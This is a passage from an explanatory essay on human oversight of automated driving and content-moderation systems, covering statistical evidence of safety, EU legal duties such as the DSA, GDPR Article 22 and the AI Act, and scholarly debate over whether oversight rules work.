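
The rule of three helps to judge whether a repair has worked. If cars illegally passed one in 500 stopped school buses before an update, they would have to meet 1,500 afterwards without a violation for the company to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. A report of several months without citations means little unless it also gives the number of stopped school buses the cars met.

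Evidence from the road takes far longer to gather for rarer harms. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Each major software change also weakens the case for counting the miles driven before it.

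Correcting a classifier's error afterwards does not undo an injury it caused. The injured person can only seek treatment and compensation, and the recordings may be essential evidence for a compensation claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.

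### Legal duties in the EU

Different EU laws require reasons, appeals or human oversight, and they fit unreviewed deployments to very different degrees.

| Rule | What it requires | Content filtering | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A specific reason for a restriction | Applies | Does not apply |
| DSA, Article 20 | An appeal not decided by automation alone | Applies, except to small platforms | Does not apply |
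| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automation | Applies to some decisions | Poor fit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Ordinary moderation is not on the list | Does not apply directly |

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. This requirement does not apply to deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

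These duties suit a content filter because they let the software act first and require human involvement only when somebody objects. They are less precise about how much a person has to do. A moderator who approves a model's suggested answers at five seconds each might satisfy the wording of Article 20 without correcting many errors. Users' rights also depend on where they live. Ault, who lives in Toronto, cannot invoke the DSA, but Hanson, who lives in Portugal, can use it to take her case to an out-of-court body, even though Meta said she could not request another review.

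Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person then normally has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Removing one holiday photograph probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but closing a business account may be. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of an account that its owner used professionally. The article is poorly suited to driving, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian is not making the kind of decision about a person that the law is meant to cover, and human intervention after a collision would come too late to prevent it.

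Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a human on the loop. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, override their output and stop them. But the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, omits ordinary content moderation. Road vehicles fall under separate type-approval laws, so Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act, including Article 14. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

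The 2026 Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 will not start to apply to robotaxis or ordinary content filters on either date.

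### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the policies ask people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments suggest people cannot do reliably. People tend to defer to bad advice and override good advice. He adds that requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting the blame to the person supervising it.

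Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. For a car, this would mean timing real interventions before treating a remote agent as a safeguard. For a filter, it would mean planting known mistakes in the review queue and counting how many the moderators catch.

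Some scholars accept much of his evidence but still see a role for oversight rules. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that institutions can be designed on the assumption that overseers are fallible, for instance by limiting their terms and having several people decide together. This could improve decisions on appeals, but a committee could not act quickly enough to brake a car.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. They argue that a person may also be there to treat someone with dignity or to take responsibility, so lawmakers should state which role they intend. Someone who has lost 20 years of photographs may reasonably want a person to hear the case, even if software would decide it equally well. Green's objection still applies when a company presents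 human review as protection against errors.

According to Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), oversight can work when the overseer has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on it and the right intentions. In Santa Monica, nobody outside the car had the power to change the outcome in time. In Austin, the remote agent had that power but did not correctly establish whether the bus was signalling. A moderator deciding an appeal can have the power to restore a post and also know the author's account of what happened, if the platform accepts written evidence and allows enough time to read it.
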